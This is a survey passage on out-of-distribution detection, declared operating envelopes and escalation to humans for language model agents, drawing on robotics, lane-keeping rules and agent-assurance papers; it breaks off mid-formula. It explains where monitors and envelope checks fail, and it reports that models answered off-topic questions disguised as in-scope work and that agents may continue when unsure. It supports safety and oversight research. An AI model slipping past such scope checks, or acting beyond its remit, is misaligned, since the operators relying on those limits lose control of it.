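# Out-of-distribution detection and deferral to humans for language model agents

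## Policies, agents and unfamiliar situations

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise inputs unlike the data a system learned from. Deferral means handing a decision to a human, or in some systems to a stronger model, instead of acting. Roboticists combine the two by limiting where a learned controller may act. Outside those limits, a person takes over or the machine does something safe, such as stopping. Language models now act too, through browsers, terminals and email accounts, and researchers are trying to work out how much of this practice applies to them.

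### Robot policies and language model agents

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do for a thermostat, or have a computer learn one from data. Many robot policies are learned from demonstrations. Human operators steer a robot through a task such as folding clothes or making coffee, while the robot records its camera images and the operators' commands. A neural network then learns from these recordings to produce the command an operator would give.

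Such policies can be brittle. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, reports that even the most capable ones remain highly sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects and to the phrasing of an instruction. Errors also compound. A small mistake moves the arm to a position that no demonstrator ever visited, the next camera image is then a little less familiar, and the next command a little worse. For this reason engineers try to keep a robot's operating envelope, the set of situations in which it may act without help, inside the range where its policy is competent. (Automated driving writes such an envelope down in advance and calls it an operational design domain.)

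A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, define one turn of such an agent as follows:

$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad O_i \sim P(\cdot \mid A_i, E_i), \qquad E_i = h(E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, A_i)$$

Here the policy $\pi$ is the language model itself, and $\mathcal{T}$ is its set of tools. $A_i$ is the action at turn $i$, $O_i$ is the observation that comes back, $E_i$ is the state of the environment, and $h$ is a fixed rule that updates this state. For example, an agent might handle refunds for an online shop. The first observation is a customer's message about a cracked kettle. The agent's first action is a query to the order database, and the database's reply is the next observation. The environment state consists of a log of everything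 so far, which the agent can read in full, and the shop's records, which it sees only through its queries. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run, from the first message to the closed case, is called a trajectory, as it is for robots.

By this definition, the model writes only part of a trajectory. Customers and databases supply the rest, so an agent may assign high probability to its next sentence even when the record it has just read is wrong.

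A language model acquires its policy in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, they adjust it on a much smaller set of chosen data, such as example conversations, completed runs with tools, and answers scored by people or automatic checks. The refund agent's ability to read an angry, misspelt complaint comes mostly from pretraining. It probably looks up the order before issuing a refund because of post-training or the shop's written instructions.

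A roboticist who has collected a few hundred demonstrations can look through them. Outsiders can rarely do the same with a language model's training data because, as Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, most developers do not release it. This difference between the two fields is shrinking, since the newest robot policies also start from large pretrained models, whose training data outsiders can rarely inspect either.

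### Distribution shift, and what "out of distribution" refers to

In this setting, a distribution is the probability of each possible situation. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) sorts shifts by what has changed. Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct response.

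In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. One example is a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. For the shop, it would be a wave of customers who write in Portuguese but whose complaints have the same right answers as before. In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ does not, as when a bad batch of kettles raises the share of claims that deserve a refund. Concept shift is a change in the underlying process. For example, if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the same message that warranted a refund last week may now warrant a polite refusal, and a detector that examines only the message cannot detect the change.

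An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it is improbable under, or far from, a reference distribution. Sinha and colleagues remark that the field has no generally agreed definition of the term and often leaves its meaning implicit. This causes confusion with language models because there are several distributions to choose from, and a claim that an input is OOD is incomplete unless it names one. For example, a Portuguese complaint about a kettle is ordinary relative to the pretraining corpus, which contains a lot of Portuguese. But it may resemble nothing in the post-training examples of tool use, or in the shop's log of past requests if those were all in English.

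A rare input does not always indicate a distribution shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish an OOD input, which comes from a different distribution, from an outlier, which may be an unusual draw from the same one. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can perform badly on rare inputs even when the distributions in training and use are identical, because its finite training set contained too few of them.

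Most of the theory of out-of-distribution detection assumes that inputs are independent of one another. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe that this assumption generally fails for a system that interacts with an environment over many steps. The refund agent's fifth observation depends on its first four actions, so a run can drift into an unfamiliar situation even though each step looked like a small, reasonable continuation of the last.

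### Unfamiliar, likely to fail, unsafe, unauthorised

People often use OOD detection when they want to be warned of something else. The table lists four properties that a situation or proposed action may have.

| Property | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Improbable under, or far from, a named reference distribution | A customer wants the refund as credit in a video game, which appears nowhere in the shop's log |
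| Likely to fail | The agent will probably not accomplish the task | An order arrived in six parcels, and the agent often miscounts parcels |
| Unsafe | The action could cause harm, even if the agent carries it out as intended | The agent is about to send a customer's home address to an unverified email account |
| Unauthorised | Nobody entitled to permit the action has done so | The shop caps automatic refunds at 200 euros, and the agent is about to pay 350 |

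The 350-euro refund shows why the difference matters. The request may be routine, the agent may be certain to pay it correctly, and the customer may well deserve the money. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would then let the request through, so the shop needs a rule about refund amounts, enforced outside the model.

In practice, too, unfamiliarity does not always lead to failure. In one of Agia's simulated tasks, two robots had to close a box whose size and proportions lay outside the demonstrations. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs. Detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs flagged every run, including the successes. The flags were arguably correct, since the boxes were new, but they did not help predict which runs would fail.

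Agents can also fail in familiar situations. Plaut, who treats much of AI safety as a problem of distribution shift, lists exceptions to this view. Some faults were already present in training, but developers either missed them because they were rare or saw them and judged them acceptable. Other harms arise when several agents interact, even though each behaves safely by itself.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

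A system may be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study will tell them how the coin will land.

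Only epistemic uncertainty is closely related to unfamiliarity. A refund agent that has processed a million complaints may still be unable to predict whether a particular customer will accept a voucher, even when the case is ordinary.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the learner is allowed to change, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note. A model that cannot separate two classes of data using one measurement of each item may be able to do so with a second. An agent can often get that second measurement with a tool call. For example, it cannot tell from the text of a complaint whether a parcel arrived, and training on more complaints would not help, but it can check the courier's tracking page. *Position* (2025), a paper on how uncertainty quantification should change for language model agents, argues for a similar reason that one aleatoric and one epistemic number cannot capture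 uncertainty in a conversation with many turns. The two categories are still useful if one asks each time what information would reduce the uncertainty and who has it.

Sometimes only a person has the information an agent needs. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on counters that were always clear, and then finds a vase in the way. Its training data are compatible with the vase being precious, worthless or due to be thrown away. Another thousand demonstrations on clear counters would not settle the question. Plaut's case for agents that ask for help starts from this problem.

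### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

A detector usually computes an OOD score, which rises as an input looks less like the reference data, and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless, familiar cases that the detector flags. Recall is the share of cases it should catch that it does flag. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 need a human. With a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 80%, the detector flags 49 of the 980 routine requests and 16 of the 20 that need a human. Staff then open 65 cases, about three-quarters of which are routine, because even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when routine requests greatly outnumber the others.

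If the detector checks every step, longer runs are more likely to trigger a false alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, a harmless run of 20 steps would trigger at least one alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, if the steps were independent. They are not, so the true figure will differ. Agia's detector avoids the problem by adding up its scores along the run and setting one threshold for the total.

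Researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that should be flagged scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues use this measure to argue that many popular scores measure the wrong quantity. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard score, based on the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images, reached an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped. Scores based on the classifier's confidence have a different weakness. A network trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane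 with high confidence, and a familiar but blurry cat with low confidence. Li and colleagues grant that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but they object that this success depends on unfamiliar inputs happening to produce odd features or low confidence.

Low confidence is also an unreliable predictor of failure. Oh and colleagues tested whether the average improbability of an agent's wording over a run predicted failure on retail customer-service tasks. The AUROC was 0.597 for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 0.469, slightly worse than chance, for Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

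### Conformal calibration

Whatever the score, someone has to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration is a way of doing so that bounds the false positive rate without any assumption about the shape of the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for detecting outliers. Set aside $n$ ordinary cases that played no part in building the detector. Compute their scores and sort them from smallest to largest. For a tolerated false positive rate $a$, the threshold is the score with rank

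$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With $n = 99$ and $a = 0.05$, this gives $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The detector flags any new case that scores higher.

This works because, if the new case is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, and the chance of that is 5 in 100.

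The argument depends on the new case being "equally likely to take any place". This requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling all 100 would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Successive steps of one agent run generally fail this condition, which is a good reason to calibrate on whole runs.

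Small samples limit the method's guarantee. For $a = 0.05$, the formula needs at least 19 held-out cases. Agia calibrated a detector for a real chair-pushing robot on ten successful runs, aiming at the 95th percentile, but for $n = 10$ the formula's threshold is the 11th smallest score, which does not exist. Using the largest of the ten scores as the threshold would bound the false positive rate at 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even with enough cases, the 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. With sets of 99 cases, the long-run rate varies from set to set around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which brings the deviation below 1 point.

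The detector's 5% target is also an average over customers. If one request in twenty is in Portuguese, the detector could flag all of those requests and no others and still meet the target. Calibrating each language separately fixes this problem but requires enough held-out cases in each language.

The guarantee does not bound recall. A random score would satisfy it while flagging 5% of ordinary cases and 5% of all others. A bound on missed failures requires examples of failures. Agia calibrates only on successful runs, so it claims no guarantee of detecting failures.

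A case from a shifted distribution breaks exchangeability, the only assumption in the proof. The calculation therefore doesn't give the probability of an alarm for the strange inputs the detector is meant to catch, and detection depends on whether their scores happen to rise. Harmless shifts can also cause false alarms. If the shop starts selling garden furniture, ordinary messages begin to mention parasols, their scores rise, and the false positive rate may climb well past 5%.

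Angelopoulos and Bates describe partial remedies. When only the inputs have shifted, and someone knows how much more or less likely each has become, reweighting the held-out scores restores the guarantee. For gradual drift, they describe a looser bound that depends on the distance, from 0 to 1, between the distribution of each held-out case and that of the new case. If every distance is 0.05, the bound on false positives for 99 equally weighted cases rises from 5% to about 15%. In practice, nobody knows the distances exactly beforehand, and once they reach about 0.5, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

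## Declared operating conditions for vehicles and for language model agents

Conformal calibration derives a limit from data, but engineers more often write limits as a list of conditions and then test the machine under them. Developers of automated vehicles have worked out this practice in detail, and since 2023 several groups have proposed similar lists for AI systems, including language model agents.

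### From flight envelopes to operational design domains

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and structural loads at which it can fly safely. The wings stall if the aircraft flies too slowly, and the loads may damage the airframe if it flies too fast. Engineers calculate these limits from aerodynamics and the strength of materials, then confirm them in flight tests. Instruments measure speed and altitude directly, so a pilot or flight computer can compare the current values with the limits at any moment.

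Describing the conditions on a road takes more than a short list of numbers. In its standard J3016, SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A framework from the US Department of Transportation sorts the conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones such as school areas and construction sites.

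An ODD also differs from a flight envelope in that it records the conditions the designers intended the car to handle. Testing has to establish separately whether the car is safe under those conditions. Two cars on the same road may have quite different ODDs because their manufacturers made different choices.

### Automated lane keeping

A lane-keeping system, as defined by UN Regulation No. 157, steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and at first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has been in force since 4 January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a database of vehicle rules, lists a maximum speed of 130 km/h and provisions for changing lanes among the main changes.

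The system may operate only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, and if the car's data recorder works. Pedestrians and cyclists must have no access to the road, and a physical barrier must separate the two directions of traffic. The manufacturer adds further conditions, such as limits on weather. The car can check most of these conditions simply, for example with a belt sensor or a map. The driver's availability is harder to check because a person can sit upright and belted while asleep, so the car also monitors signs such as eye closure and head movement.

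The car's exit from its ODD may be predictable well in advance, as when the planned route leaves the motorway, or detectable only late, as with roadworks, heavy rain or missing lane markings. In either case, the car issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take back control. According to UNECE, if the driver is watching a film on the car's built-in display, the display switches off as soon as the demand begins. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, turning on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

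At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs about 160 more to stop at 4 m/s². Lane keeping therefore has to work for roughly half a kilometre after the car recognises that it must hand over, or about 200 metres at 60 km/h. For an exit known in advance, the regulation requires the car to demand a handover early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver does not respond. When only braking at 5 m/s² or harder could prevent a collision, there is no time for a request, so the car performs an emergency manoeuvre on its own.

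A system must therefore ask for help well before it reaches the limit of what it can safely do. A refund agent that detects a problem only after sending the payment has asked too late, however good its detector is. Software has an advantage over a car because many of its tasks, though not all, can pause without danger. A later section covers what an agent does while it waits.

### Human categories and learned ones

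Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that the categories people use, such as motorways, rain and roadworks, may not describe the limits of a learned component. They argue that a written domain works for conventional machines for two reasons. First, engineers design the physical parts for a stated range, such as a temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the machine leaves it. Second, the operator understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers did, and can step in when something is wrong.

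A neural network receives arrays of numbers, not the concepts people use to describe operating conditions, such as "motorway". People list fog as a condition because they find it difficult, but a network may cope with fog and fail on something no person would have thought to list. Ryan and McDermid's examples include an object detector that labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost information about the pedestrian's path, and failed to warn a distracted safety driver.

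The position paper proposes questioning the trained model until its actual domain becomes clear, then designing monitors and safeguards around the gaps. It recommends retraining the model only when a gap is dangerous and no other measure would deal with it more effectively, partly because each round of training may move the boundaries again. The paper is short, reports no experiments, and acknowledges that the feasibility of this approach is unknown. The difficulty it describes is still real, because adding conditions to a list makes the human description more precise without necessarily bringing it closer to what the network learned.

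Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, address a similar worry by relying less on the learned component and adding a conventionally engineered guard that can override its actions. Because such guards can intervene too often and too crudely, for example by slamming on the brakes, they suggest using several, each matched to a very small domain that they call a micro-ODD. In slow traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may suffice. On a fast road, the guard would look further ahead using cameras, with the images interpreted without AI, and would adjust the car's speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard.

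With this design, engineers don't have to discover what the neural network has learned, because each micro-ODD is set by the limits of a guard they understand. The design relies instead on the detector to pick the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough that engineers could conceivably build the detector without machine learning, but they do not demonstrate this.

The arrangement is harder to copy for language models. As Bloomfield and Rushby observe, there are few ways to perceive the context of a conversation without using AI again. An agent's actions are easier to check than the situations it encounters. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the refund amount in a tool call with a limit, but deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint, a legal threat or a joke requires interpreting it.

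### Domains for risk assessment

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was an early paper to apply the operational design domain (ODD) to general AI models. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a model that people may use for anything, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. An AI assessor should likewise define the intended use first and assess each use separately.

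Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories: the application domain, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they identify in each. One row of Khlaaf's example concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training set represented some groups poorly. The row lists human health as the domain, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic, and a missed cancer in a patient whose skin is not white as the potential effect.

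Khlaaf's list is a tool for people to use before deployment. Several of its categories describe who might suffer harm and how, whereas the conditions in J3016 describe where a car may drive. A running agent could not use the list to detect that it had left its domain unless someone first turned the list into conditions that a program can evaluate at every step.

### A formal envelope for an agent

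Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, attempt such a translation. They define an agent's operational envelope as a tuple of five components:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \Pi, \Sigma, \Phi, \Gamma, \Lambda \rangle$$

$\Pi$ is the set of actions the agent may perform, and $\Sigma$ is the set of subject areas in which it may work. $\Phi$ contains safety properties that must always hold, $\Gamma$ contains regulatory rules, and $\Lambda$ is the agent's level of autonomy. At level L0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at L1 a person approves its plan. At L2 it acts within its bounds and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it works alone and reports afterwards.

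The example agent looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of report with the authorities, or escalate, but it may not approve a loan or execute a trade. Its subject areas are money laundering, customer identity and sanctions. Its safety properties include a ban on telling customers that it has reported them and a requirement for an identity check before it opens an account's records. Its autonomy level is L2.

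A run of the agent is a sequence of states and actions, $\langle s_0, a_0, \dots, s_n \rangle$. The run complies with the envelope if every step $i$ satisfies

$$a_i \in \Pi \;\wedge\; \mathrm{domain}(s_i) \subseteq \Sigma \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{\varphi \in \Phi} \varphi(s_i) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \gamma(s_i, a_i)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and the large version of the symbol means that every member of the set must hold.

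The term $a_i \in \Pi$ requires the action to be on the permitted list. If each action is a call to a named tool, a program can look up the name on the list. For the refund agent, "issue refund" would be on the list and "change customer's address" might not be.

The condition $\mathrm{domain}(s_i) \subseteq \Sigma$ requires every subject in the current state to be within the agent's scope. This is much harder to evaluate. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle cracked and scalded her hand. The message concerns a return, which is in scope, and perhaps also an injury claim, which is not. Somebody has to build the function that turns a state into a list of subjects, and since the state is mostly text, that function will probably be another learned classifier, with its own errors.

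The term $\varphi(s_i)$ is true when a safety property holds in the current state. A property such as "verify identity before opening the account" concerns the order of events, so a program can evaluate it only if the state includes a log of past events. Finally, $\gamma(s_i, a_i)$ is a condition on the action and the state together. The shop's 200-euro cap would belong in this term. A 350-euro refund passes the first term, because refunds are on the list, but fails this one.

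The condition does not include the autonomy level $\Lambda$. An L2 agent is supposed to escalate when unsure, but a run in which it was unsure and carried on with permitted actions satisfies all four terms. Meeting the condition can therefore show that an agent kept to its permissions, but not that it deferred when it should have. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) defines a similar envelope that specifies conditions for escalation as well as permitted actions. The proposal is untested, and the paper illustrates it with a fictional bank. It also recommends that, where feasible, the system enforce important prohibitions independently of how the agent interprets them.

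An agent can stay within its permissions and still make mistakes. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the normal process, to compare new customers with a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test in simulation revealed the fault, but checking the agent's permissions would not have, because screening names was its assigned task.

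To find such faults before deployment, Tuan and Sanyal generate test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios and 125 regulatory requirements, their method reached 48.3% regulatory coverage, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customer types. Its advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Coverage below one half suggests that testing an agent throughout its declared operating conditions is much harder than writing them down.

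### Checks at successive stages

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can enforce an envelope, because the information it needs arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods.

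Before the robot has observed anything, a user layer can check its plan against the instructions and the home's policies, and would reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours. An operational layer then estimates the state of the world and decides whether the robot may act in it. This layer removes the visit to Room 15, which is closed for a clinical procedure, and allows the robot to use the dim corridor to Room 12 at reduced speed. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits the force of its arm and stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor. The furniture in Room 18 has been rearranged, so this layer reports the problem to the layers above, which can then revise the plan.

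The ODD belongs in the operational layer. Bensalem and colleagues define it as a certified subset $\mathcal{W}_{\mathrm{ODD}} \subseteq \mathcal{W}$ of all the world states the agent could reach. Three of its dimensions are physical, perceptual and contextual, much as for a car. They add governance (who has authorised what, and where) and social norms such as privacy. Within the domain, the layer can still vary the agent's autonomy level, its permitted tools and how long it may work before the next checkpoint. They also distinguish this check from out-of-distribution detection. A detector can establish that an input differs from the training data without determining whether anybody certified the system to act in the present state of the world.

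Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the layer delivers its guarantee with some probability, and the guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; \max(0,\; p_U + p_O + p_F - 2)$$

whether or not the failures are independent. Three layers that each hold with probability 0.99 give at least 0.97. At 0.9 each the bound is 0.7, and at 0.6 each it is zero. The chain rule gives an exact value, $p_U \cdot p_{O \mid U} \cdot p_{F \mid OU}$, where each later factor is the probability that a layer holds given that the earlier ones did.

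Nobody can yet fill in these numbers for a language model agent, for reasons that Bensalem and colleagues list. The steps of a run depend on one another, so the usual statistical bounds do not apply. Replacing the underlying model means estimating everything again. If the same model serves in several layers, one fault may disable them together. Their claim that three layers are the minimum also fits robots better than office software, since an agent that writes emails has no physical force to limit. The separation between permission and circumstances does apply to language model agents. If the courier's tracking service goes down, for example, the refund agent's instructions are still valid, but it can no longer find out whether a parcel arrived. An operational check could then withdraw its permission to pay refunds until the service returns.

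### Profiles for financial agents

Banks have a practical reason to want such declarations, since regulators and customers need to know what an agent may do. In a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for the claim that a particular agent functions reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment $D$ the boundary is

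$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

Here $T$ is one of five autonomy tiers, $O$ is the operational design domain, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and $C$ is the set of surrounding controls, such as spending caps and restricted credentials. The draft grades twelve classes of action largely by how reversible they are. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible.

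The tiers are adapted from the levels of driving automation, and each specifies a fallback as well as a degree of autonomy. For example, a trade-surveillance agent at tier T3 closes low-scoring alerts by itself and passes any unknown pattern to a person. A card-fraud system at T4 approves or declines payments in milliseconds, too fast to ask a person, so software must block anything outside its bounds and the system must have a tested safe state.

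Hsu and colleagues attach the profile to a deployment rather than to a model. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access in a test environment than with live credentials. A new tool, wider access or a model update that could alter tested behaviour ordinarily voids the profile. This addresses a problem that is smaller for cars, because an agent's owner can connect one more service in an afternoon and change what the agent can do.

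Under the draft, the agent itself should also recognise when a request, an observation or a resource lies outside its assessed domain, and then "halt, refuse, or escalate", as its profile specifies. For instance, a market research agent should refuse to take part in a margin call. If the agent carries on after leaving its domain, the claim in its profile is false. In lane keeping, sensors and maps separate from the steering policy do much of this recognition, but here the language model has to do it itself unless the bank adds another check.

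### How well models keep to a stated purpose

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest form of this, which is whether models can refuse questions unrelated to their job. It defined 21 agents, including a bank's helpdesk, a personnel assistant and a medical appointment scheduler. Each was a language model with a system prompt, meaning instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The prompt described the agent's purpose, what it may and must not answer, and what to do with questions outside its scope.

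The test had three kinds of question. Legitimate ones, 50 for each agent in each language, came from OpenAI's GPT-5, and three people checked them. Plain off-topic questions came from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For the disguised off-topic questions, another language model rewrote each of the 3,351 exam questions to sound like part of the agent's work while preserving what it asked. A request to write a mixed number as an improper fraction became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. (Lei and colleagues abbreviate "out-of-domain" as OOD. In their usage it means outside the agent's remit, not unlike its training data.)

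The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of legitimate questions accepted and the average share of off-topic questions refused. It is low if either share is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The table gives results in English for seven of the models.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Combined score |
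|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B (Mistral AI) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B (Alibaba) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (Meta) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

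Most of these models accepted nearly all legitimate questions and refused nearly all plain off-topic ones, but they refused far fewer of the disguised ones. In the main comparison of twelve models with downloadable weights, only Mistral 24B refused more than half of the disguised questions in English, and it also refused 27% of the legitimate ones. Letting a model reason at length before answering had inconsistent effects. The 32B version of Qwen-3 went from refusing 97% of plain off-topic questions to refusing 38%, while the 30B version became one of the best performers in the study.

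One mistake also made the next more likely. When Llama-3.3, acting as the personnel assistant, had just answered a disguised question, its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. This matters for agents because they work in many steps, all of which stay in the model's context. A check on the opening request gives little information about how well the model will keep to its purpose ten steps later.

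Lei and colleagues tested two additions to the end of the user's message. The first told the model to forget the preceding text, return to its system prompt and then respond. With this addition, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and accepted almost as many legitimate questions as before. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. The second addition asked the model to restate the question in its shortest form before responding. It was usually less effective against disguised questions, but often led to fewer rejections of legitimate ones. A developer would have to test either addition on the model in use.

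These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The best scores also need qualifying, because Lei and colleagues report that a further disguise led both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question. But answering an exam question does little harm, and a human clerk might also have answered the one about fractions. The experiment is only indirectly relevant to tools, since it tested whether models decline to discuss something, not whether they decline to use a tool. Still, if a model answers questions outside its remit when someone rephrases them, a developer should hesitate to make its judgement the only safeguard on a payment system.

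### Scope and familiarity in four cases

The exam questions in OffTopicEval were public, and the models had very probably seen many of them in training, but the agent was not authorised to answer them. A request can be familiar or unfamiliar whether or not it is authorised, which gives four combinations. In the table, "familiar" means similar to the requests in the shop's log.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
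|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A 40-euro refund for a cracked kettle, within the return period | A routine refund of 350 euros, above the 200-euro cap |
| Unfamiliar | A 60-euro refund for a parasol, a product the shop began to sell yesterday | A refund as credit in a video game |

The cracked kettle case should pass both a check of the operating envelope and a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but neither guarantees a good result. The agent may still miscount parcels or misread a date, as the screening agent in Vietnam misread names.

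Only the operating envelope stops the 350-euro refund. The envelope check has to run outside the model so that the wording of the customer's message cannot affect it.

The parasol is the reverse case. The refund is on the permitted list, the subject is returns, the identity check has taken place and the amount is below the cap, so all four terms of Tuan and Sanyal's condition hold. Yet the agent may not know that the shop sells parasols in two parts and that customers often return only one. Staff could add a condition to the envelope that sends all garden furniture to a person, but they would have to think of it first, and they would define it in their own categories. Ryan and McDermid's objection applies fully here, because the model may handle parasols correctly but fail on a phrasing that no one at the shop would have singled out.

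A request for a video game credit should trigger both checks. The agent then needs someone with the authority to grant the missing permission and someone who knows how such credits work, and these may be different people. If the agent reports only "outside my limits", staff have to work out which kind of help it needs.

The table also shows a difference between actions and situations. A list of permitted actions can forbid everything it does not mention, so a new kind of action is blocked even if nobody foresaw it. Situations have no comparable default. Hsu and colleagues describe the operational design domain as an open set, unlike the other parts of their boundary, and their preliminary list for finance already has 52 uses. A rule that rejected every situation not on the list would reject most real customers, because each customer's letter is slightly different.

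A declared envelope is most dependable when its conditions refer to records outside the model, such as a tool name, an amount, a date or a credential, and less dependable when someone must interpret text to decide whether a condition holds. It also doesn't show how much experience the policy has had with the current case. To find that out, roboticists measure how close the current situation is to the demonstrations.

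## Training coverage of a robot policy and how it is monitored

A learned robot policy also has unwritten operating limits, because its reliability depends on the demonstrations it was trained on. Training coverage is the degree to which those demonstrations include situations similar enough to the current one for the policy to handle it reliably.

Agia points out that a situation can lie within the range of the training data and still be in a part where the data are too sparse. Suppose 200 demonstrations show a robot picking up a mug, and in 190 of them the mug stands on the left half of the table. A mug on the right is within the range of the data, but the policy has only ten examples of it. If $p(s)$ is the density of the training data at state $s$, the covered region is

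$$C = \{\, s : p(s) \ge c \,\}$$

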